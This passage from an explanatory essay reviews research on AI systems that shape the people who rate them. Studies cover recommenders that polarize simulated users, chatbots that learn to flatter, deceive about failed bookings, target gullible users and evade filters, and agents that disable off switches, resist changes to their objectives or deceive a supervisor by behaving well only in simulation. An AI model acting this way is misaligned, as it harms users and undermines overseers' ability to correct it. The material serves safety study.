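Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their recommender a better chance of finding a long-term strategy. It sends a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A strongly left-wing user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post she sees tends to raise her click rate on left-wing posts, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on a finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social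 media can increase polarization.

A right-wing post costs the recommender 0.3 expected clicks at the start, and each left-wing post to a fully polarized user brings 0.35 more than before. If it takes $k$ right-wing posts to polarize her fully, this beats sending only left-wing posts when

$$0.35\,(30-k) > 0.3\,k,$$

which holds for any $k$ up to 16.

The recommender learned such a scheme. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, sent mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, and sent mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It could not polarize centrists, so it sent them what they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans checked the policy in 10,000 sessions with each of five simulated users. Repeated training kept producing the same strategy.

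The strategy also appeared with four users whose preferences were not in the training set. This required limited generalization, because the recommender's only inputs are how many posts of each kind it has sent and how many the user clicked on. It therefore cannot distinguish a new user from an old one with the same counts. An agent that works from conversations or photographs would have to recognize a similar opportunity in different data.

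The choice of algorithm matters more. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy. They avoided deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network and is closer to industrial practice, because it might have learned a harmless policy even though tampering earned more reward. That choice suited testing whether tampering is the best policy in their simulation, but it doesn't show whether a platform's own algorithm would learn to tamper.

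They also compared the recommender with a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to the source with the most clicks per post. The rule earned about as many clicks. They infer that the algorithm tampers even when policies that don't exploit tampering do nearly as well. But about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the rule polarizes the user a little too. A fairer comparison would be with a recommender that avoids polarizing posts as soon as it can identify the user's side.

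Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, got a milder result by simulating different users, who are drawn towards views close to their own but pushed away from distant ones. The recommender, a deep Q-network, earned a point per click and lost a point if the user left. It shifted users' beliefs only a little on average and did not favour extreme posts. However, users gathered around two positions, which widened the gap between left and right while making extreme views rarer. When Sparr rewarded only clicks on far-left and far-right posts, the recommender drove users to both extremes.

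The simulated users probably explain much of this difference. Sparr's users are most likely to click on posts close to their own views, wherever those views lie, so a reward based only on clicks gives the recommender little reason to change their views. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, a polarized user clicks more often. The algorithms also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the simulated users.

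In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to detect how a recommender would shift users' preferences before it goes into use. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to serve well. Users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender on long-run engagement and a myopic one on immediate engagement. They then valued the items users chose according to three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

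| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-run recommender got the most engagement, but from items that would have had slightly negative value to the users as they were at the start. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less.

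For the penalized versions, Carroll and colleagues added the other two measures to the training objective with equal weight. This raised the long-run recommender's total over all three measures from 6.33 to 16.05 and lowered its engagement by 2.21 points. Since they trained it on this total, the rise mainly shows that an algorithm can optimize it. It doesn't establish whether the total is a good measure of what users should want.

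A platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. It estimated the total for the unpenalized long-run recommender at 8.91, when the true value was 6.33. It therefore understated the problem in the recommender that most needed flagging, though it still ranked the penalized version higher. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not all real settings will be like this.

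### From simulated users to real ones

In a simulation, researchers can observe a user's preferences directly and rerun the same user with a different recommender, so they can test whether an algorithm discovers a shaping strategy when one exists. The simulation can't show how easily real people's preferences change, because the researchers had to assume that when they wrote it.

The assumption can decide the result. In the model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user starts with opinion $x_0$ and keeps getting posts with opinion $u_0$, on a scale from −1 to 1. If she clicks on everything, her opinion approaches

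$$\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)u_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the weight that her original opinion keeps. With $\eta = \tfrac12$, a firm opponent of a bill who gets only posts in its favour ends up neutral. If she instead gradually cuts down her use of the platform, her opinion returns to where it started.

Some researchers use language models as simulated users instead of writing rules for preference change by hand. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films, and they rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. They tended to give higher ratings to the kinds of film they had seen most, especially after more than 20 pages. Repeated exposure is known to affect people in a similar way, but a language model may have learned this effect from texts about people, so the match is weak evidence that simulated users would respond as people do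 in new situations. *SimUSER* calls for further validation on other data.

Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret because even large-scale experiments on recommenders' effects reach opposite conclusions, according to the review of earlier work in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). Guess and colleagues, for example, found no short-term filter-bubble effects on political attitudes, but a short experiment could miss a strategy that takes months to work.

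A large randomized field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), followed users for longer. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good, and the campaign backfired by making the platform more engaging. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, and the changes in engagement persisted after the campaign ended. The researchers used changes in feed content, conversion rates and differences between users to help distinguish this from simple persuasion or novelty. The experiment is good evidence that a live recommender can turn a brief change in users' behaviour into a lasting one. But the campaign caused the initial change, so the experiment doesn't show whether a recommender would learn to cause one itself. To test that, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender trained on months of engagement or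 one trained on immediate clicks, and later measure their preferences outside the feed.

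## Do language models learn to influence the users who rate them?

The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation could send three kinds of post, and its only information about the user was counts of posts and clicks. A chatbot can write anything, and its users often tell it who they are, what worries them and what they hope to hear. Developers first train the language model behind it to predict text, then train it further to produce replies that people rate highly. These raters were traditionally paid annotators, but companies have also become interested in ratings from their users, which are free and keep arriving.

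A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. When a user rates the replies, she also reveals more about herself in her messages, and the chatbot can learn to treat her differently from other users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings leads to manipulation.

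### Four settings with simulated users

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from 2024 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and, in that role, rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes replies like those rated thumbs up more likely and replies like those rated thumbs down less likely. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

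| Setting | What the user brings | What earns high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful wish, such as to keep gambling or to steal | Encouragement | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or a table, which fails out of the user's sight | No mention of the failure | To claim success, ask for more details or talk the user out of going |
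| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user goes ahead and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A question that gives away the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the therapy chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely harmless, apart from some of its advice. It explored only through random variation between its replies, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Each conversation was a single reply with an immediate rating, so the chatbot, unlike the fitness coach, didn't have to get through two bad weeks first. If a slightly more indulgent reply gets a slightly better rating, each round of training can build on the one before. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way, so the result isn't limited to one small model, though all of these models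 are now old.

In the experiments so far, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is plausible for the failed bookings, which users could not see, but not for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Some had profiles describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement, while those with profiles describing them as independent rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating the rest properly.

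A short calculation shows what such targeting requires. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is susceptible, given everything in her profile and messages. If a harmful reply gains $g$ points from a susceptible user and loses $l$ points with anyone else, it raises the average rating when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l.$$

With $g = l$, $q$ has to be above one half. If 2% of users are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 49. The chatbot therefore needs a cue more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest, and the profiles contained one.

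The chatbot can also learn to target susceptible users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In one variant, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than it had learned to exploit gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may prompt a safety-trained model to be more careful. In another variant, the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

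Half of the users in these variants were susceptible, so the chatbot could misjudge some users and still gain from behaving harmfully. It behaved harmfully towards susceptible users less than four times as often as towards the others. If it could distinguish users no better than that from a conversation, and the gain from harming a susceptible user equalled the loss from harming anyone else, it would do better to treat everyone well when only 2% were susceptible. The finding about 2% therefore depends on profiles that are probably more revealing than most real ones, although a chatbot that remembers months of someone's messages might not need a profile.

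### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour did not fall by much.

The second was a filter, in which another language model read each conversation and discarded those it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. Filtering often helped, but none of its four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter let this through, even though its input showed that the booking had failed and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

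In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. After filtering, the ratings still favour the most pleasing of the remaining replies, which will often be those that were almost harmful enough to be removed.

Standard tests would have missed much of the problem. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the scores didn't differ. A test made of quiz questions includes no users who seem gullible, so it doesn't trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved some scores but didn't eliminate the behaviour in therapy conversations. To detect it, a developer would have to inspect conversations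 with the same kinds of users as in training.

Checking the chatbot's reasoning for openly bad intentions would not have helped much either. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasons before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

### Pleasing a user and changing one

In the therapy setting, a gambler who wants encouragement gets it and gives a high rating, without the model having to change anything about him. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". They think "tampering" suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a user's preferences or values.

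The booking chatbot makes the user believe she has a ticket, but it doesn't change her standards, and she would rate the reply badly if she knew the truth. The advice setting is closest to the coach that lowers its user's standards, because the chatbot influences what the user does, which then influences his later ratings. For example, the chatbot plays down the risks of gambling, and the user tries it, enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. But Williams and colleagues wrote his enjoyment into the simulation, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

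### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models by scoring their answers to prompts on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and so probably amplified the shift.

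This can happen without a fault in any single signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 points lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 6 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, flattery wins when

$$6w > 3(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ is above one third. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no weights. It also doesn't blame the thumbs alone. The update included changes to memory and fresher data as well, each of which had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

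User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests generally looked good. It gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

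The case is good evidence that training partly on real users' ratings can make a widely used chatbot more eager to please, but not that a chatbot learned to change its users. As OpenAI describes the training, each answer is scored separately, so the score doesn't reward making someone easier to please next month. The update was also in use for only a few days, and OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone's standards changed.

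The trials on live users are more likely to produce such an effect. They compare versions by users' ratings and by how much people use them. If the same people keep the same version throughout a trial, a version that makes its users easier to please will score higher. The trial would then act like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, although a short trial leaves little time for a version to change its users.

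An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the mistake on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Whether this helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If the later ratings come from someone the chatbot has had weeks to influence, the change may discourage flattery but reward the chatbot for lowering the user's standards, as happened with the fitness coach.

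### What real users rate highly

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts which messages from the chatbot Meta AI will receive a "love" reaction. Its developers trained it on a million conversations, a tenth of which contained a "love" reaction. People tended to give these reactions to encouraging messages, messages that ended the conversation on a good note, and factual answers they believed were correct. The model often gave its highest scores to warm farewells and was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. The developers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone.

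Farewells are a good example of gaming. People may react to a goodbye because the conversation was helpful, but a chatbot that maximized the predicted reaction could say goodbye warmly and early, whether or not it had helped.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could do more damage than flattery or farewells, by giving people false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements with the chatbot's or leading them to act against their own values. It calls this potential for disempowerment. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chatbot they studied. They had language models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude agreed that the user was the victim of a government plot.

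Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of all three kinds, received a thumbs up more often than average.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs up was still above average if the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average if she had acted against her values or adopted a judgement that was not her own. Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings by noting that the signs of those two harms often include regret. A user who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote can give it a thumbs down, but one who now wrongly believes that her family is spying on her has no reason to. Ratings may therefore reward harms that users don't notice, though they can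 correct the others.

These ratings don't show what people would have thought of a better answer, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody rated two different replies to the same message. A person who came to have a suspicion confirmed might have given a thumbs up to any sympathetic reply. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, but the users who give ratings may have changed as much as the model did.

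Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to a chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose the best. Choosing from more answers did not noticeably raise or lower the share of disempowering ones. This is some evidence against the results of Williams and colleagues, because a reward model trained for more than user satisfaction did not strongly favour the harmful replies, although it didn't discourage them either. The test is milder than training, since it selects from answers that the chatbot already gives. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot became more extreme because each round started from the result of the last. The program that judged which answers were disempowering was also noisy, so the test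 could have missed a small effect.

Pleasing a user can still change his beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that the conversations most likely to distort beliefs usually escalated, with the user asking for confirmation, Claude giving it, and the user then building on it with a bolder claim. By the end, the user may have believed what he had only suspected at the start. We can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude did this because it had learned that users with such beliefs give better ratings, or simply because it was agreeable at every step.

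### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

A chatbot can learn to change its users only if some of its replies change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the chatbots moved people another 4.6 points beyond that.

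The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot to a human's speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly failed to recognize a persuader who made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. If users rate a chatbot by how much they feel they have learned, training on their ratings would do little to reward accuracy.

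The effect extended to donations in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a chatbot raised donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The difference in donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading limits what a single conversation can do, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot that people use every week. The fitness coach would still gain overall if its user's standards stayed low for only two weeks, and it can renew the effect with every plan.

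Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the chatbots to persuade, so their results show how well chatbots can persuade, not what they learn from ratings. The study also tested opinions about public policy, which may be easier or harder to change than a user's standard for a good answer or training plan.

### What has been shown only with simulated users

Evidence from real people covers only separate parts of the process. Some people rate flattery and confirmation highly, chatbots can change people's opinions, and a developer that trained on user ratings got a more sycophantic model. Researchers have observed the full process only in simulation, where a chatbot influenced users, trained on the resulting ratings and became better at influencing them over many rounds. The findings that chatbots target a small, susceptible minority and switch to subtler steering after filtering also come from simulated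 users.

Running the same experiment on people would be expensive, and in the therapy setting it would mean encouraging real addictions. Williams and colleagues instead cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can make a language model better at convincing annotators that its wrong answers are right. A model can't target annotators individually, so Williams and colleagues consider this result a conservative estimate of what could happen with users. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm come from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. This is suggestive at most, since it doesn't establish that the training caused the behaviour.

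These simulations did not produce a scheme like the coach's, which accepts low ratings first. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and led to no more harm than training on conversations of one or two turns. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

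## Does judging the future by the present reward remove the incentive?

The fitness coach gains by lowering its user's standards because the later ratings come from a woman who has learned to be content with strolls. One proposed remedy is to score all ten weeks by the standards she has today. By those standards an easy plan deserves a 3, so two discouraging plans followed by eight easy ones earn

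$$4 + 4 + 8 \times 3 = 32,$$

against 60 for honest coaching. Returning to honest plans after the two discouraging ones would earn 56, which is still a loss.

This is current-reward optimization. Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF optimization, for "reward function", and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary agent that chooses an action at time $k$ maximizes the expected value of

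$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

which scores each future state by the reward function in force when that state arrives. A current-reward agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Only the index on $\Theta$ has changed. The agent still predicts how its actions will affect the world, but it scores every prediction with its current reward function. It can't influence $\Theta_k$, which was set before it chose. If the user revises the reward next week, the agent will use the new function for next week's choice, so her corrections still take effect.

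### Planning for a change of objective

An agent that adopts a new objective whenever its user revises the reward may undo its own work. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, it could spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal, then receive the correction and push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency. Whether it leads the agent to resist correction depends on whether the agent accounts for future changes to its objective when planning.

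Suppose the coach's user is training for a race but would switch to swimming after week five. The coach would then get a new reward and write swimming plans, which the present reward scores at 2 each. If the coach lets her switch, it earns

$$5 \times 6 + 5 \times 2 = 40$$

by the present reward. A few remarks in week one about how dull it is to swim lengths would keep her running, at a cost of one point, and the total would be 59. A coach that foresees its own change of objective will make the remarks. It would do so at any cost below 20 points.

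This is still user shaping, but the coach now has an incentive to keep her current preferences from changing rather than to make her easier to please.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent of this kind TI-considering, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. It treats its own later choices as those of other agents with other objectives. To plan, it works backwards: it computes what it would do in the last week under every reward function it might have by then, uses the answer to choose for the week before, and so on back to the present. In the causal influence diagram, its reason to interfere is the path

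$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

where the first reward function scores $R_3$. The agent's action affects its next reward function, which affects its next action, which affects a state that it cares about now. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their objectives for this reason.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions by the present reward. At each step it looks for the best policy under the present reward, takes that policy's first action, and plans again with whatever reward it has by then. A TI-ignoring coach expects 60 points if it says nothing about swimming and 59 if it makes the remarks, so it says nothing. When its user takes up swimming in week six, the coach writes swimming plans, having never tried to stop her.

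The agent expected 60, but the true figure by the old reward was 40, and its expectation will be wrong whenever a user changes her mind. The safety of the design depends on this mistake. The agent may even be able to predict the switch correctly, as long as it doesn't use the prediction when it compares plans. But training that rewards the agent for actual outcomes, as judged by its earlier objective, would tend to correct the mistake and produce a TI-considering agent. Everitt and colleagues note that optimizing a hypothetical objective may further constrain how developers can train such an agent.

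The TI-ignoring coach has no reason to prevent the switch or to protect it. If the best running plan fills every free evening, she may never get to the pool. The coach also won't prepare for a change that she has announced. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, raise a similar problem with scheduled interruptions. If an operator switches a robot off at two every night, the robot should accept the shutdown but also wind up its tasks in time. They think handling such interruptions may require a completely different solution.

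The advantage of a TI-considering agent is that it guards its reward function against accidents and intruders. If a stranger tried to get into the coach's account and set it to reward crash diets, the TI-ignoring coach would have no motive to keep him out. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice open, since it depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. For a user who expects to correct her agent often, the TI-ignoring design seems better, with ordinary computer security to keep strangers out.

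### Two claims and three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues claim that the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it, and that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function at all. "Preserve" is meant loosely here, since the agent can accept a new function as long as every policy that is best under the new one is also best under the old one. For example, a TI-considering coach would have no incentive to stop its user from doubling all her marks.

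The claims rest on three assumptions, each of which says that certain arrows are missing from the diagram:

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's own actions, so there is no arrow from $\Theta_t$ to any later state.
- **The reward function is uninformative.** Knowing it does not help to predict the next state once the present state and action are known.
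- **The reward function is state-based.** When the agent asks what a future state is worth, the answer depends on that state and not on the reward function in force by then.

The claim about TI-considering agents depends on all three, but the claim about TI-ignoring agents doesn't depend on the second, since such an agent plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions. A TI-considering agent, however, might provoke a correction because the user's reaction would reveal something useful about what will happen next.

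In the rocks and diamonds world, where the reward starts out with the wrong signs, the best policies differ as the claims predict:

| Agent | What it does about its reward | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both signs to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the squares that flip the signs | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor flips the signs | Diamonds |

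The TI-considering agent leaves its reward alone but still fails at the task, because the reward it protects was wrong from the start. The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because the user's square is next to its starting point, so the agent gets corrected on its way to the objects. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to visit her and would keep collecting rocks.

Live ratings can easily violate the assumption that rewards are state-based. Suppose the designer defines the coach's reward as whatever number the user types on Sunday. That rule never changes, so the coach can apply its "present" reward function to week ten and get the 9 that she will type after her standards have fallen, which means shaping her earns 80 again. The remedy requires a record of her present standards that the coach can use to evaluate plans it hasn't sent yet. A reward model can serve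 as this record, but a star rating or a click can't, because it doesn't exist until she gives it.

### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

Everitt and colleagues took the idea of ignoring a future change from Orseau and Armstrong, who wanted robots that don't learn to avoid being switched off. Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, for a reward of 0. Trying to fetch a box is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator never meant to teach it.

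Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions. Interruptions must sometimes fail while the agent is learning, because otherwise it might never explore enough, but the chance of failure can shrink towards zero.

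Whether a learner has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

A related algorithm, Sarsa, moves it towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the agent really takes next. When the operator shuts the robot down in the rain, $a_{\text{next}}$ is the shutdown, so Sarsa lowers its estimate for going outside. Q-learning uses the best action available, which is to carry the box, whether or not the operator allowed it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, but that Sarsa becomes so if it draws the next action in the formula from its own uninterrupted policy.

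They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealized agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one could build this agent, but the proof counters the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will inevitably resist being switched off.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that the same difference may also apply to changes of reward, with some variants of Sarsa being naturally TI-considering and Q-learning TI-ignoring. Part of their support comes from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), in which four algorithms were trained in three small worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random.

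In the remaining world, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Taking a shortcut earns one point more than doing the task properly in either setting, and the real task earns two points more than the simulated one. But if the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first tests its policy in simulation. If the policy takes the shortcut there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses three points.

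| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries the shortcut in both places and gets caught |
| Sarsa, using its own intended next action | No | Yes | Tries the shortcut in both places and gets caught |
| Sarsa, using the action that really happens | Yes | No | Stays in the simulation and takes the shortcut |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Does the task properly in simulation and takes the shortcut in reality |

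Evolution strategies treat the policy as a black box and keep whatever changes raise its total reward, so they learned to deceive the supervisor, which gave the highest reward. The two algorithms that ignore interruptions got less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The same algorithms also drink the whisky, because they ignore anything that overrides their actions, including drunkenness.

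The two versions of Sarsa differ only in which next action goes into the formula. This refutes earlier researchers' view that what matters is whether an algorithm evaluates the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or a different one, as Q-learning does.

These results concern changed actions and don't extend to changed rewards. In the update formula for Q-learning, $r$ is the reward the agent actually received. If a live user gives that reward, it reflects her standards at the time, so the algorithm adds up the ratings $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ like any ordinary agent. The recommender that learned to polarize simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans' experiment used Q-learning. To make the coach a current-reward agent, its designer would also have to rescore its past experience with the present reward model before the coach learns from it.

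It is also unclear whether the approach extends to chatbots, which developers mostly train with methods that adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Evolution strategies also search for policies directly, and their behaviour is a reason for caution, although they differ in many ways from the methods used on chatbots.

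### When preferences also drive behaviour

The assumption that the reward function is private is plausible when the function is a file on a company's server, but it can fail if other programs can read the file. The agent might then gain by changing its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. When the reward function stands for a person's preferences, the assumption is hardly ever true. Her preferences determine both how she marks the coach's plans and whether she gets up to run.

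Suppose the coach's user skips three weeks out of ten, and the present reward model gives a skipped week 0. Honest coaching then earns $7 \times 6 = 42$. The coach could instead spend the first week frightening her about her health, which the model scores at 4. If she never skips a week after that, the total is

$$4 + 9 \times 6 = 58.$$

The coach gains 16 points by changing what she wants, and the reward model is the same throughout. Current-reward optimization removes the gain that comes through her ratings and leaves the gain that comes through her behaviour:

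$$\text{plan} \to \text{preferences} \to \text{behaviour} \to \text{reward}.$$

It makes no difference whether the designer counts her preferences as part of $\Theta$ or the state. If they belong to $\Theta$, the reward function is not private, so the claims do not apply. If they belong to the state, the claims may hold, but they concern only the file on the server.

Influence of this kind isn't always bad. A coach that gets a reluctant woman to enjoy running has changed her preferences too, and most people hire a coach partly for that. The present reward scores both methods equally as long as they get her to run, so the coach will use whichever works better.

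Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that scores his whole life by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by the preferences he has by then. Carroll and colleagues point out that this loss can be made arbitrarily large.

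They count the work of Everitt and colleagues among the approaches that resemble this "initial reward" objective. The two are very similar when the agent makes its first choice, but a current-reward agent updates its objective later. Once Derek hates poetry and the reward model has been updated to reflect this, the assistant will stop encouraging him. This keeps him from spending his life on poetry, but it comes too late to prevent his decision to become a poet. If his old ambition returned, the assistant would start encouraging him again.

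The same difference matters for Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If he starts out as one, the initial-reward objective gives the recommender an incentive to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to win him back if he loses interest. A TI-ignoring recommender would not try to win him back once it had registered his change of mind, but until then it would show him the conspiracy theories he likes, which keep him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically retraining the reward model may not help with this lock-in, because Bob would confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories.

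### Freezing the reward or updating it

A developer can get the same protection more crudely by never updating the reward model. Then $\Theta_t = \Theta_k$ at every later time, so the two formulas above agree. An ordinary agent is therefore a current-reward agent without any special training.

The drawback is that nobody can correct the reward model. Some of its errors are present from the start, and the agent can learn to exploit them, as in the Atari experiment. Others appear because the user changes. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging these patterns after he would have begun to question them himself.

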